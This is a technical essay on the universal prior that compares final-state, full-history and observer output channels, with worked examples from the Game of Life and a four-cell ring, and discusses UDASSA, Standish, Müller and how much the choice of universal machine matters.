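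Xu's reply doesn't give any of the weights. For any universe and any string, some channel extracts the string, since a channel can always list it. Such a channel has about as many bits as the string, so it adds very little to the string's probability, and the universe contributes nothing to the prediction. A short channel contributes far more than a long one, so the reader's doubts about the two proposed outputs still matter. To find what a particular universe adds to the probability of some data, we still have to work out which of its short channels print those data.

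## Choosing between the final state and the full history

In a universe with a law F and a starting state s₀, applying F repeatedly gives the states s₁, s₂, and so on. A final-state channel prints one of these states, s_T, and stops. A full-history channel prints every state in order, starting with s₀, for as long as the universe runs. Xu's reader suggested these two outputs, which differ in how many bits they take and in what someone can predict from them.

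### The bits for stopping

Either channel has to turn a state into a string. If the universe has a fixed number of cells, the program can print them in a fixed order. But on the infinite grid of the Game of Life, a program that tried to print all of s₀ would never reach s₁, so it has to print a finite window. Changes in Life spread by at most one cell per step, so a pattern that starts in a three-by-three square lies within a square 2t + 3 cells wide after t steps. The program can print that square row by row.

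In this format, the state of the R-pentomino at step 1,103, when it settles down, has about 4.9 million bits, of which 116 are ones. The full history up to that step has about 1.8 billion bits, but its program is shorter, as long as the program may go on printing afterwards. That program contains only the law, the start and an instruction to print every state, so its length is about K(F, s₀), the description length of the law and the start together. The program for the final state must also contain the stopping time T, so its length is about K(F, s₀) + K(T).

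An arbitrary T near a billion adds 30 bits, or 41 with the self-delimiting code from the first section. Much larger numbers can add fewer bits if they have short descriptions. Xu suggests the busy beaver numbers, the largest that halting programs of a given size can produce. But such numbers are rare, and because the sum of 2^(−K(T)) over all T is at most one, all the final-state programs for a universe together have at most about as much weight as the program for its history.

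A stopping rule can replace the number. "Stop when nothing changes" tells the program to compare each state with the one before, and it takes the same few bits no matter how late the universe stops changing. But the universe may never stop changing. The R-pentomino, for example, produces groups that blink forever and gliders that keep moving. "Stop when an earlier state recurs" would work for the blinking groups alone, but not with the gliders, because they keep moving away and no earlier state recurs.

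A finite grid has finitely many states, so one must eventually recur. Cornu and Hilhorst (2018), in *Density decay and growth of correlations in the Game of Life*, ran Life on square grids with opposite edges joined, from tens of thousands of random starts. The grid entered a repeating cycle of small separate objects, sometimes after thousands of steps. Some objects stood still, and nearly all the others alternated between two forms. If even one object alternates, the grid never stops changing, so a rule that waits until "nothing changes" will almost always fail on a large grid.

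No algorithm can decide in general whether a stopping rule will fire. Consider a universe that is itself a Turing machine, with a counter that goes up by one at each step until the machine halts. "Stop when nothing changes" fires in this universe exactly if the machine halts, which no algorithm can decide for every machine. Life has the same problem because it can simulate any Turing machine, as *Structure and computability of preimages in the Game of Life* (Salo and Törmä, 2023) recalls. A program could check the grid at each step for the pattern that signals a halt, but if the pattern never appears, the program will run forever without printing anything, and its weight will be part of the missing probability in M.

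### One version of the prior for each channel

The final state fits the halting version of the prior, m. An endless history has weight only under the sequence version, M, because its program never stops.

The following table gives the approximate program lengths, leaving out constants.

| Output | Length for m | Length for M |
|---|---|---|
| The state at time T | K(F, s₀) + K(T) | K(F, s₀) + K(T) |
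| The history up to time T | K(F, s₀) + K(T) | K(F, s₀) |

In m, even the history needs K(T) bits, because its program has to stop after exactly T steps, whereas the program can continue past T in M.

Xu's account uses both versions. He defines the prior using machines that print a whole string, as in m, and predicts the bit after 0101 by comparing the probabilities of 01010 and 01011. Later he discusses a channel that reads one cell at regular intervals forever. Taken literally, his definition gives this channel no influence on any data, because its program never finishes a string. His examples make sense if the prior is M.

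Using m to predict the next bit also has a more basic problem. Suppose the data so far are n ones. The shortest program that prints them, adds another 1 and stops is about K(n) bits long, and so is the shortest program that adds a 0 instead. The probabilities of the two strings under m therefore differ by at most a constant factor. When they are rescaled to sum to 1, the probability of a 0 stays above some fixed positive level, however large n is. Under M, it tends to zero, as the first section showed. M is therefore the right choice for forecasting a continuing stream of data.

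### A ring of four cells

A universe with four cells is small enough to work out completely. The cells sit in a ring, and each holds a 0 or a 1. A cell is 1 at the next step only if it and both its neighbours are 1 now. There are 16 possible starts, each with probability 1/16, as it would be if the program read the start from the next four random bits of its tape.

| Start | Number of starts | After one step | After two steps |
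|---|---|---|---|
| Four ones | 1 | 1111 | 1111 |
| Three ones | 4 | A single 1 | 0000 |
| Two ones or fewer | 11 | 0000 | 0000 |

In a row of three 1s, only the middle 1 has a 1 on both sides, so only it survives the first step. It then has no 1 beside it, so it disappears at the second step. Nothing changes after that, so any stopping time from 2 onwards gives the same result.

We can compare three channels that run until time 2: the final state, the full history, and a record of one cell at times 0, 1 and 2.

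| Channel | Possible outputs and their probabilities |
|---|---|
| Final state | 0000 with 15/16, 1111 with 1/16 |
| Full history | 16 different strings of 12 bits, with 1/16 each |
| One cell at times 0, 1 and 2 | 000 with 8/16, 100 with 6/16, 110 with 1/16, 111 with 1/16 |

The histories all differ because each begins with a different start. The single cell begins as 0 in eight of the starts, and a 0 never turns into a 1, so these eight give the record 000. In the other eight, the cell begins as 1 and stays 1 after the first step only if both neighbours are 1. Two starts meet this condition, and they differ only in the cell on the far side of the ring. The record is 110 if that cell is 0 and 111 if it is 1. The remaining six starts give 100.

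With the same law and the same starts, the same data can have very different probabilities under the three channels. If the first four bits are 0000, the final-state channel gives them probability 15/16, while the full-history channel gives them 1/16, because only the empty start begins that way. If the program reads the single cell for one more step, it prints 0000 with probability 1/2.

The forecasts also differ. In the full history, the first four bits are as unpredictable as coin flips, and they determine the other eight. In the final state, the first bit is 0 with probability 15/16, and the other three always match it. For the single cell, the second reading is 1 with probability 1/4 if the first was 1, and the third is 1 with probability 1/2 if the first two were both 1.

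### Recovering the past from the end state

Fifteen different pasts lead to the state 0000 because the ring's law is irreversible, so different states can have the same successor. If the law and the channel take L bits, specifying the starting state takes four more, so each past has weight 2^(−L−4). These weights add up, giving the final state 0000 a weight of 15 × 2^(−L−4), which is almost 2^(−L). Recovering the full history from this final state takes about 3.9 further bits (log₂ 15) to specify which past it was.

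Suppose instead that the law is reversible, with each cell copying its left-hand neighbour, so that the pattern moves one place around the ring at every step. The 16 starts lead to 16 different final states, each with probability 1/16. Anyone who knows the law F and the stopping time T can run the universe backwards and recover the whole history, so given F and T, the final state and the start have the same description length up to a constant.

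However, both must be known. Under the copying law, the state 0010 could have come from 0100 in one step or from 1000 in two. If T is unknown, different pasts still contribute to the same final state, even though no two states have the same successor.

Life is irreversible, since an empty grid and a grid with one live cell both lead to an empty grid. Finding a past for a given state can also be very hard. Salo and Törmä designed patterns for which finding a state one step earlier amounts to solving an arbitrary tiling problem. They deduced that no algorithm can decide, for every state that repeats regularly across the grid, whether it has a predecessor.

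In *What can oracles teach us about the ultimate fate of life?*, Salo and Törmä (2022) had already proved that for every n, some state of Life can occur after n steps but not after n + 1. The set of possible final states therefore shrinks with every extra step, no matter how late the simulation stops.

### Forecasts in time and in space

The full history suits someone who wants to predict what happens next. Its bits come in chronological order, so a predictor that has worked out the law from earlier states can forecast later ones. In a final state, the next bit is the next cell in the row, so a predictor can learn how cells at the same moment are related but not what happens afterward, because the program stops there.

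The distance over which cells' values are related depends on the pattern. Cornu and Hilhorst measured how strongly the values of two cells depend on each other as Life settles down from a random start. They estimated a characteristic distance of about 50 cells at late times, although they found it hard to measure in the final state itself. In ordinary debris, then, a reader can infer little about one part of the grid from another part several hundred cells away.

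In *The Ultimate Fate of Life Is Not Shared*, Gan, Li and Zhu (2026) studied the states of Life that can still appear at arbitrarily late times. They found a finite pattern that occurs in some of these states and whose 90-degree rotation occurs in others, but no such state contains both. A reader who finds one of the two in such a state can therefore rule out the other everywhere else on an infinite grid.

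The proof, which uses a computer for two steps, works backwards in time. The first pattern can only have come from states that contain a vertical strip of cells with particular values, and the strip gets longer further back in time. The turned pattern likewise requires a horizontal strip. Far enough back, the two strips would have to cross, but they need different values in the cell where they meet. For a finite stopping time T, the argument rules out the pair only up to a distance proportional to T.

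Neither channel prints what an observer inside the universe would record. Suppose the ring starts at 1110. The full history is 1110 0100 0000 and the final state is 0000, but a record of the second cell reads 110. This record consists of the second, sixth and tenth bits of the history, and neither output begins with it. The program therefore also needs a rule for picking bits from the history to predict an observer's data, and that rule depends on whether the data are a single moment or a whole stream of experience.

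### Translating one output into another

Many differences between output formats hardly matter. A program can print a finite grid row by row or column by column, and a short routine converts one into the other. If a computable routine converts each string in one format into a distinct string in the other, the two strings' description lengths differ by at most a constant, and their probabilities under m differ by at most a constant factor.

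M is more demanding because the routine has to work while the data are still arriving. Printing the states of a finite history in reverse order preserves the information. But a routine that reverses the order can't write its first bit until it has the last state, so it never writes anything if the history is endless.

Extracting the state at time T, s_T, from a full history takes a program about K(T) bits. To rebuild the history from s_T, the program needs F, T and, if the law is irreversible, enough extra bits to choose among the possible pasts.

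A more serious difficulty arises when a universe never stops but each of its cells changes only finitely often. The cells' lasting values make up a limit state, which can naturally be called the final state even though the universe may never reach it at any particular time. A monotone machine can't output this state by copying the cells' current values, because it can't correct a bit after writing it. It has to determine that a cell won't change again before writing its value, and there may be no way to do that.

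Schmidhuber dealt with such cases by using general machines, which can go back and overwrite any output bit. The output converges if the machine revises each bit only finitely often, even if nobody can tell when the last revision happens. A general machine can print a limit state by copying the current state onto the output tape and correcting the copy after every step. The program doesn't need a stopping time or a stopping rule, so its length is about K(F, s₀), the same as for the full history.

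Convergence requires every cell to settle eventually. Suppose the output lists the cells of the R-pentomino's infinite grid in a spiral from the centre, so that every cell has a fixed place. The gliders don't prevent convergence, because each cell they cross settles once they have passed. But the machine has to revise some cells in the blinking groups forever, so the R-pentomino has no limit state, even though most of the grid around it settles.

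Schmidhuber also defined an intermediate type, the enumerable output machine, which can revise its output only if the new string comes later in alphabetical order. Changing a 0 to a 1 satisfies this condition, so the machine can print the limit of any universe whose cells can switch on but never off.

Revision can save an unlimited number of bits. Schmidhuber's example is the halting probability Ω, the chance that a machine halts when coin flips supply its program. A program can approach Ω from below, as it can M, by adding the weight of each program that halts. The first n binary digits of Ω take about n bits to describe on an ordinary machine, but at most some multiple of log n on an enumerable output machine, because that machine can keep correcting the digits as more programs halt. Schmidhuber proved that general machines have a similarly unlimited advantage over enumerable output machines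 for some other strings.

The invariance theorem holds only between machines of the same type, so it doesn't bound these gaps. With an interpreter, a monotone machine can simulate a revising machine on its work tape, but it can't take back what it has printed. Schmidhuber showed that a revising machine can give strings probabilities that exceed a monotone machine's by an unlimited factor.

A monotone machine could print every revised version of the output in sequence, separated by commas. Schmidhuber rejected this because the machine would print other things besides the result. It would print a full history. The history determines the limit state, but a reader who has seen only part of it may not be able to tell which cells have settled.

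Unrestricted revision has a drawback too, because it makes the prior harder to approximate. Schmidhuber proved that no general procedure can determine whether a program's output converges, even if the procedure may change its answer any finite number of times. An algorithm can approach the prior M from below, but for the prior based on general machines, no algorithm can even produce estimates that eventually settle on the right values.

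### Are the final states of Life nearly uniform?

Xu's reader claimed that if the output is the final state of Life, the string will be almost all zeros or almost all ones. Both kinds of string already have a high prior probability, so the reader thought agents on the grid would have little to influence.

The second possibility can't occur if the grid has stopped changing. Elkies (1997), in *The still-Life density problem and its generalizations*, proved that at most half the cells can be live in a pattern that never changes. But a program that stops at a chosen time can print all ones. Suppose every third column starts live and the rest start dead. Each live cell has two live neighbours and survives, while each dead cell has exactly three and becomes live, so the whole grid is live after one step. Every cell then has eight live neighbours, so the whole grid is dead after the second step.

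For random starts, the claim about zeros is nearly right if we count cells. In Cornu and Hilhorst's simulations, 30 per cent of the cells were live at the start and about 2.87 per cent at the end. Their formula for large grids suggests that a grid 512 cells wide typically takes a little over 20,000 steps to settle.

But a string of mostly zeros can still be complex. A 512-by-512 grid with this density has about 7,500 live cells. If their positions were independent, recording them would take about 49,000 bits. The true figure is lower because nearly all the live cells belong to a dozen or so common kinds of object. Even so, the grid probably has more than a thousand objects in irregular places, and describing them takes thousands of bits unless the starting state has a short description. A string of 262,144 (2^18) zeros has a high prior probability because a very short program can produce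 it, but this doesn't carry over to ordinary final states.

Final states can also be much fuller than this if someone designs the starting state. For example, two-by-two blocks of live cells separated by single empty lines cover four ninths of the grid and never change (*Conway's game of life is a near-critical metastable state in the multiverse*, 2014).

Blocks can store a message if they are spaced further apart. A 512-by-512 grid contains 16,384 four-by-four tiles, and any selection of them can have a block in the middle. No dead cell then has more than two live neighbours, so no new cell becomes live and each block lasts forever. Each tile stores one bit by either having a block or not, so the final state can hold any message of 16,384 bits.

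The harder question is whether agents that arose on the grid could write such a message. A commenter on the post *Agency in Conway's Game of Life* expects nearly all of a random grid to turn into stable debris, and isn't sure anything could clear or rearrange it in a controlled way. If something could, the commenter thinks the same strategy would work everywhere, because random debris is statistically the same across the grid.

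Some final states are beyond the reach of any agent. Salo and Törmä (2022) found a stable pattern with a part whose only possible predecessor is itself. Nobody on the grid could build this pattern, because that part has to be there from the start. On the ring of four cells, control is even more limited, since nearly every starting state leads to the same final state. How much control agents have over a final state depends on the law and on what else is on the grid. The reader's argument doesn't show that agents have little control in every universe, or even in every version of Life.

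The reader's other objection, about the full history, is stronger. By the time intelligent agents evolve, the program will already have printed more bits than anyone could read. With the growing square window, the history of a small pattern takes up about 4t³/3 bits by step t, so if agents first appear at step one billion, about 10^27 bits come before anything they do. They can't affect any of those bits, and any data string of realistic length ends long before they arrive. A final-state channel with a late stopping time avoids this by printing only what is on the grid at the end.

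### When the choice matters

The universal prior contains both channels, but the choice between them matters when someone fixes one convention in advance. Schmidhuber defined a universe as its full history, so two universes with different pasts are different even if they end in the same state. On the ring, the history in which every cell is always 0 has probability 1/16. If a universe were defined by its final state instead, the empty universe would have probability 15/16.

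The choice between the final state and the full history also matters when a calculation uses only part of the prior, as any practical calculation must. Suppose a law and an initial state together take 100 bits, and the calculation covers programs of up to 120 bits. It then includes the full history if the instruction to print it is short. It leaves out the state at an arbitrary step near one billion, which needs about 41 more bits, but may still include the state at a step with a very short description.

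A limit on running time favours the history even more, at least for its early states. In Schmidhuber's speed prior, the probability of a string is at most 2^(−Kt), where Kt is the smallest possible total of a program's length and the base-two logarithm of its running time. Simulating 2^30 steps before printing anything therefore adds at least 30 bits to this total, even if the number 2^30 is easy to describe. Simulating 10^(10^100) steps adds more than 10^100 bits. The history channel avoids this wait because it prints the first state immediately.

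The phrase "the weight of a universe" leaves the same choice unstated. In the example with 100 bits for the law and the start, the program that prints the history has a weight of about 2^(−100), while the program that prints the state near step one billion has a weight of about 2^(−141). The final state may have a much higher probability than 2^(−141), because programs with other starts, stopping times or laws can print the same string. Two people who agree on every law and starting state could therefore give the same universe very different weights.

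## Using one observer's experience as the output

The third choice of output is a single observer's experiences or records. A program of this kind computes a universe, finds one observer in it and prints only those experiences or records. Wei Dai used this choice in a theory he proposed on everything-list, a mailing list about the idea that every possible universe exists. The theory's name, UDASSA, combines "universal distribution", another term for the universal prior, with "absolute self-selection assumption". According to the wiki page *UDASSA*, Paul Christiano apparently reinvented the theory in 2011.

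*UD + ASSA* (Finney, 2005) states the view briefly, and *Summary of UDASSA* gives the definitions. An observer moment is a stretch of someone's experience so short that nothing perceptibly changes within it. Under the self-selection assumption, you treat your present moment as a random draw from all observer moments, with the odds given by the universal prior. A moment's weight is therefore the combined weight of all the programs that print it, and you should expect yours to have a high weight.

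According to the summary, most of this weight very probably comes from programs with two parts, one that creates a universe and one that selects the observer. These are the universe program q and the observer channel s of the earlier sections. A moment is a finished string, so the halting version m applies. The summary also assumes that only patterns of information exist, but the calculation doesn't need this assumption, so someone who believes in ordinary physical objects can use the same weights.

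### Observers who are easier to find

Suppose two people in the same universe have exactly the same experience, so neither can tell which one they are. The universe program and the instructions for decoding a brain are the same for both. If specifying the location takes 100 bits for one person and 90 for the other, the second has 2^10 = 1,024 times the weight of the first. Each of them should be 99.9 per cent confident of being the second.

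Differences of this size arise easily. For example, a building might have 1,048,575 numbered rooms, each with an identical occupant, and a channel that gives the room number in the self-delimiting code from the first section. Room 1 takes 4 bits, room 10 takes 11 and room 982,093 takes 31. The occupant of room 1 therefore has 128 times the weight of the occupant of room 10 and about 134 million times the weight of the occupant of room 982,093. Room 1 has 53 per cent of the total weight, so every occupant should think they are probably in room 1. If they all bet a dollar on it at even odds, all but one would lose.

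The unequal weights look like a good reason to reject the theory, since nothing about the occupant of room 1 makes that person more real than the others. But they have an advantage when the building is infinite, because infinitely many people can't all have the same probability if the probabilities are to add up to one. With the room code, the total weight is finite, and all the rooms beyond number 1,048,575 add only about 6 per cent to it.

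The advantage also applies when you don't know which building you are in. One rival rule multiplies each universe's probability by the number of people in it who share your experience. That rule makes you certain that the building is infinite before you look outside. With this channel, UDASSA makes the infinite building only slightly more likely than the finite one.

### Copies of an observer

*Summary of UDASSA* states that even exact copies count. Their weights add, as the weights of the identical files did in an earlier section. But whether this favours universes with more copies depends on the channel.

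Suppose a fair coin decides how many copies of a person to make. Heads puts one copy in room 0, and tails puts one in room 0 and another in room 1. A channel that names the room needs one bit, so each room has half the channel's weight. In the tails universe, programs that read either room print the person's experience. In the heads universe, room 1 is empty, so the half of the weight that belongs to programs reading it produces no output. A copy who wakes up should therefore give heads a probability of 1/3. But another channel could use a random bit only when there are two occupants to choose between. It would print a copy's experience whichever way the coin landed, so the probability of heads would be 1/2.

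So the number of copies matters less than the share of possible readings that land on a copy. This is relevant to a puzzle about Boltzmann brains, which are chance fluctuations of matter that briefly match the state of somebody's mind. *Law without law* describes an imaginary, enormous universe in which one person, Bob, lives on a planet and 10^90 fluctuations match his state exactly. If we simply count copies, Bob is almost certainly a fluctuation.

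For example, suppose Bob's state has 1,000 bits and a random fluctuation matches it with probability 2^(−1000). For about 2^299 (10^90) fluctuations to match, there must be about 2^1299 in total, so a channel needs 1,299 bits to pick one out by number. The matching fluctuations then have a total weight of 2^299 × 2^(−1299) = 2^(−1000). A channel could instead search for a fluctuation in exactly Bob's state, but it would have to contain that state, which also takes 1,000 bits.

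Locating the Bob on the planet takes only 111 bits by Hutter's count of stars, planets and people. If decoding takes the same number of bits in each case, he has 2^889 times the weight of all the matching fluctuations combined. This assumes that the laws and his location determine his state. Any chance events recorded in his memory add to the 111 bits, and if his whole state were noise, the advantage would disappear.

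### Larger observers

Size affects the weight if the channel specifies a point in space and reads whatever mind is there. If a mind runs on a computer whose wires are two atoms thick, two equally long channels lead to it, one for each layer of atoms, so it has twice the weight it would have on wires one atom thick. An observer would need 1,024 times the volume to gain the 10-bit advantage in the earlier example.

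Supporters of UDASSA see this as a strength because, if the thick computer splits into two thin ones, nobody has to decide at which instant a second mind came into existence. The same two channels still find the same two layers after the split, so the total weight doesn't change.

However, removing one layer would halve the mind's weight without the mind noticing. If weight measures how much a future matters, moving the mind to the thin computer would be as bad as flipping a coin and shutting down the thick one on heads, which hardly anyone would accept.

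A different channel avoids this result by specifying a point inside the computer at an early time and following the computer from there. If the computer later loses a layer, locating it still takes about the same number of bits. If the computer splits, specifying which half to follow takes one more bit, so each half gets half the weight.

### Moments and streams

An observer channel follows a machine through time, so it can either print one momentary state and stop or print a stream that grows with the observer's experience. This is a smaller-scale version of the choice between printing a final state and printing a full history.

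A momentary state needs extra bits to specify the time, as a final state does. Picking out one second of an 80-year life typically takes about 31 bits. A stream of experience needs only a starting point and a rule for following the observer.

Moments and streams also give different expectations about the future. Suppose a machine copies a person at noon and copies the copy at one o'clock, leaving three people. If their moments just after one o'clock take equally many bits to locate, each moment has a third of the weight. For a stream, the channel needs one bit at each split. The original went through one split and each of the other two went through two, so their shares are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Before noon, the person should therefore expect to remain the original with probability 1/3 if the output is a moment, or 1/2 if it is a stream.

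*Summary of UDASSA* asks whether someone is first one pattern of information and then another, but leaves the question open. A strict supporter could reply that nobody becomes anybody, because there are only moments with weights, and that people should base their decisions on those weights.

Memories offer a partial way around this, because a moment's string includes what the observer remembers. Among the moments in which the observer remembers today, we could compare those in which the observer sees the coin land heads with those in which it lands tails. But m gives poor forecasts, as the previous section showed. M gives better ones, but it applies to streams, which keep every bit printed to them.

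### Standish's observer as the machine

UDASSA has a fixed universal machine that runs all the programs. Standish (2018), in *Why Occam's Razor*, gives this job to the observer. He starts with all infinite strings of bits, which he calls descriptions, and makes them equally likely. An observer O reads a description from the beginning and, after finitely many bits, attaches a meaning s to it. The probability of a meaning is

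P_O(s) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all beginnings p to which O gives the meaning s,

where |p| counts the bits that O has read. For example, an observer might take every description that begins with 0 to mean a calm sea, 10 to mean rain and 11 to mean a storm. These meanings have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. A meaning that needs few bits is more likely because the observer ignores everything that follows.

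No program generates the descriptions, and nothing has to specify the observer's location, because the observer doesn't read them at a place inside a simulated universe. Standish also requires the description to be compatible with the observer's existence. He concludes that we should find ourselves in one of the simplest universes that can contain observers.

His test case is the worry that, if every possible universe exists, ours may stop being orderly at any moment. A description in which air molecules assemble into a fire-breathing dragon would have to specify the states of about 10^30 molecules. Even at one bit per molecule, this multiplies the probability by 2^(−10^30).

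Standish's argument relies on two incompatible assumptions. He requires the observer to finish reading every description, because an observer who never finished would cease to exist. But to connect P_O with ordinary description length, he also assumes that O is a universal machine. A universal machine runs forever on some inputs, so an observer who always finishes can't be universal. Such an observer never reads more than some fixed number of bits, so there are only finitely many possible meanings. P_O is then still a legitimate prior, but it lacks the guarantees that dominance gives to M. What counts as simple also depends on the observer, and a sufficiently odd one could give the dragon a three-bit description.

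He also mentions an observer that attaches a new meaning after every bit. That observer has no such limit, and its experience is a stream instead of a single moment.

### Müller's world derived from observer states

The physicist Markus Müller, in *Law without law*, keeps the universal machine but doesn't assume that there is a universe. He starts from the observer state, a finite string that encodes everything available to an observer, including memories and unconscious information. If the present state is x, the rescaled universal prior gives the chance that the next bit is a. Müller means an objective chance, not a degree of belief. For example, an insect crawling over the edge of a table will probably fall, even if it can't hold beliefs about falling.

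He then derives something that looks like an external world. Let μ be any computable rule that gives probabilities for the next bit. With probability at least 2^(−K(μ)), the observer's chances converge to those of μ as the state grows. The proof combines dominance with the prediction theorem, by which the forecasts converge to those of μ if μ produces the bits.

Besides printing the observer's bits, a short program for μ usually has internal states, and the observer's record depends on only a small part of them. An observer who models this hidden process can predict what comes next, and will naturally call the process the external world. Traced backwards, the process leads to a simple initial state, which Müller compares to the Big Bang.

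The derivation gives a weak guarantee. For a law of 160,000 bits, Hutter's larger figure for known physics, the guaranteed probability of convergence is only 2^(−160,000). Adding up the guarantees for all laws doesn't show that convergence to some law is certain, and Müller says he doesn't know whether it is.

### Two observers in one computation

If each observer has a separate stream of chances, it isn't obvious that two observers share a world. Müller addresses this with reading functions, which extract an observer's state from the state of the whole computation and so serve as output channels for streams. For two observers, Alice and Bob, the function f_A reads Alice's state and f_B reads Bob's.

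Suppose a computation flips a fair coin at each step and stores all the results. Let f_A read the whole list and f_B read every second result. When the list is 0110, Alice's state is 0110 and Bob's is 10. Müller requires that Bob's state either stay the same or gain one bit at each step, and that it never stop growing. Both conditions hold here, since Bob gains a bit at every second step.

Bob's next bit now has two probabilities. One comes from Alice's world, and in the coin example it is 1/2 for each outcome. The other is the universal prior's forecast from Bob's state alone, which in Müller's theory is Bob's actual chance. The definitions don't require the two to agree, but Alice's world and f_B are both computable, so the probabilities they give for Bob's bits are too. The prediction theorem therefore applies to Bob's stream, and the difference between the two probabilities tends to zero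 as his state grows. If Alice is nearly certain that Bob will see the sun rise, his own chance of seeing it will eventually be close to the probability she assigns.

This may fail while Bob's state is short. Suppose his state takes 10,000 bits to describe, but the laws of Alice's world together with f_B take more than 160,000. A program that lists his state and continues in some entirely different way is then much shorter than the program for Alice's world, so his actual chances may have little to do with what she sees happen to him. Müller calls Bob a "probabilistic zombie" in this case. He argues informally for the comparison of lengths and presents it as a reasonable conjecture.

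The agreement can also fail if Bob dies or loses his memory. In one of Müller's examples, a meteorite kills Bob with probability 99 per cent, and in those outcomes there is no state of Bob for f_B to read. Rescaling assigns all the missing probability to continuations in which Bob has a next state, so from his own point of view he always survives.

Müller suspects that Bob's survival with his memories intact is an artefact of the theory, because a state can gain bits but never lose them. He would prefer a theory in which any state can follow any other, but he doesn't yet have one. In UDASSA, by contrast, a moment can contain as few memories as we like, but there is no rule for getting from one moment to the next.

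### Can anyone work out the weights?

Someone can accept the universal prior as a model of induction and still doubt that it helps people work out which observer they are. Suppose ten identical people sit in a row. Which end a channel favours depends on whether it numbers them from the left or the right, and a channel that searches for the largest hat favours the person wearing it. UDASSA gives no definite answer until somebody finds the shortest channels on a particular machine. The coin example shows that even the choice between 1/3 and 1/2 depends on which channels are shortest.

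Because we don't know which channel is shortest, it is sensible to give all ten the same probability. But the answer then comes from our ignorance about the prior rather than from the prior itself. We also can't extend this approach to an infinite row, where unequal weights were supposed to be useful.

GreaterWrong's *UDASSA* offers a more general defence. The likelihood ratio between UDASSA and any other rule for choosing an observer has a bound that depends only on the other rule's complexity. This is the same dominance argument, applied to rules for choosing observers instead of predictors. The bound helps someone with a long record of data, because enough data can outweigh any fixed factor, but it is little help to someone who has just woken up in a numbered room and has to place one bet.

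Another objection is that UDASSA seems to predict the wrong kind of data. The laws of physics already refer to particles, so a channel that reports what one particle does may need few extra bits. A channel for a person's experience also needs decoding instructions. We might therefore expect the data to be a particle's track. *Summary of UDASSA* restricts the comparison to objects of roughly our own nature and complexity. Other theories about which observer you are also assume that you are an observer, so UDASSA is no worse than they are in this respect, but the restriction is still an extra assumption that the prior doesn't supply.

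The shortest program also might not keep the universe and the output channel separate. A program could use the same bits twice, first as the code for the laws and then as the coordinates of a location. Specifying an observer at that location would then add almost no bits to the program, however long the coordinates were. The length of a location's coordinates is a reliable guide to how many bits it adds only if the best programs contain few such shortcuts.

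### Why Dai gave the view up

In a comment that *UDASSA* quotes, Dai says this was his main approach until he gave it up in favour of updateless decision theory (UDT). Under UDT, people choose the policy that turns out best overall, without first working out which of several identical people they are. In the building with 1,048,575 rooms, betting on room 1 costs the occupants $1,048,573 in total. If they all matter equally, they turn down the bet under UDT, and nobody needs a probability of being in room 1.

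Someone could still use the universal prior to decide how much each occupant matters, and the bet would then look good again. But these weights would be a preference, and preferences don't have to follow program length.

In *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, Dai (2007) called the view flawed, though possibly a step towards a more general account of rationality. His more basic worry was that people would program it into an AI, which could then never accept that anything non-computable exists, whatever evidence it saw.

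The worry goes back to a thought experiment about a halting oracle, a device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop. No algorithm can do this, so the universal prior gives such devices probability zero, and no amount of evidence can raise a probability of zero. This suggests that we shouldn't base a theory of everything on the prior unless we are certain that oracles can't exist. *Problems with the Universal Distribution* (Finney, 2005) acknowledges the difficulty.

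The damage to prediction is smaller than this implies. Suppose an oracle says whether each of the first million programs stops. An ordinary program can reproduce the answers if it is given the number that stop. It runs all million in parallel until that many have stopped, and the rest must run forever. The count takes at most 20 bits, so M gives the full list of answers a probability of at least 2^(−20 − c), where c covers the program's fixed instructions. Each time M gives an answer a probability below one half, the probability of the list at least halves, so this can happen at most 20 + c times in a million answers.

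A predictor that used M would therefore anticipate nearly all of the oracle's answers while assigning zero probability to the oracle's existence. Dai's objection still applies to anyone who wants to know what exists as well as what will happen next. Using Schmidhuber's machines that can revise their output would remove this counterexample. Such a machine can write "no" for every program and change it to "yes" if the program stops. But it can't print the answers of a stronger oracle that determines which programs stop when they can consult the first oracle.

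## Checking how much depends on the choice of machine

Every program length in the previous sections is measured on some universal machine and may differ on another. The invariance theorem limits the difference to the length of an interpreter, but an interpreter can be long. When a calculation ranks one output channel above another, the ranking may therefore reflect the universe or only the machine. One way to check is to repeat the calculation on a second machine.

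### Two channels that change places

Suppose a program for the Game of Life, with the R-pentomino as its starting state, takes 200 bits on a universal machine U. Channel A prints the centre cell at every step and takes 30 bits. Channel B prints a distant cell and takes 50 bits, because its coordinates are longer. If we ignore overheads, the complete programs are 230 and 250 bits long, so the program with A has 2^20 (about a million) times the weight of the program with B.

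We can build a second machine, V, that starts by reading one bit. If the bit is 1, V treats the rest of the tape as U would. If the bit is 0, V runs the rest of the tape as a universe program and prints what channel B reads from that universe. V is universal because any program for U also works on V once a single 1 bit is added to the front.

| Program | Length on U | Length on V |
|---|---|---|
| Life with channel A | 230 bits | 231 bits |
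| Life with channel B | 250 bits | 201 bits |

On V, the program with B has 2^30 (about a billion) times the weight of the program with A, although the law, the starting pattern and the two cells are the same as before. If both channels have printed the same data so far but will print different next bits, the two machines give more weight to opposite forecasts.

We can't dismiss V as a bad predictor, because it gives every string at least half the probability that U gives it. Each of U's programs needs only one more bit to run on V. In the other direction, an interpreter that runs V's programs on U takes a little over 50 bits, because it has to include channel B.

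The lengths of the two interpreters limit how much the choice of machine can change a ranking. Let a be the length of the interpreter for V on U, and b the length of the interpreter for U on V. Moving from U to V can shorten one program by at most a bits and lengthen the other by at most b, so a lead of more than a + b bits on U is still a lead on V. In the example, a + b is a little over 51 bits and the lead was 20, so the bound does not guarantee that the lead holds on V.

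If both interpreters are c bits long, the odds between two programs can change by a factor of 4^c. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) derives the same factor for one hypothesis's share of the total weight, and warns that such constants may be large because they grow exponentially with c.

Müller gives a more extreme example in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*. He takes a string of a million coin flips, which has a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000) on an ordinary machine, and builds a machine that prints the whole string when its program is the single bit 0. The string's probability on this machine is more than one half. The machine is still universal, because when a program starts with 1, it runs the rest of the program as the ordinary machine would.

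### How large the constant is

The interpreter for U on V takes one bit, but interpreters between real programming languages are usually much longer. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* imagines a dialect of Python in which programmers must type every letter or digit outside quotation marks ten times. Any ordinary Python program, however long, can be converted to this dialect by adding about 44 characters, or 352 bits, instead of making it nearly ten times as long. Python's exec command runs quoted text as code, so a programmer can put the original program in quotation marks and type exec in front of it, with each letter of exec repeated ten times.

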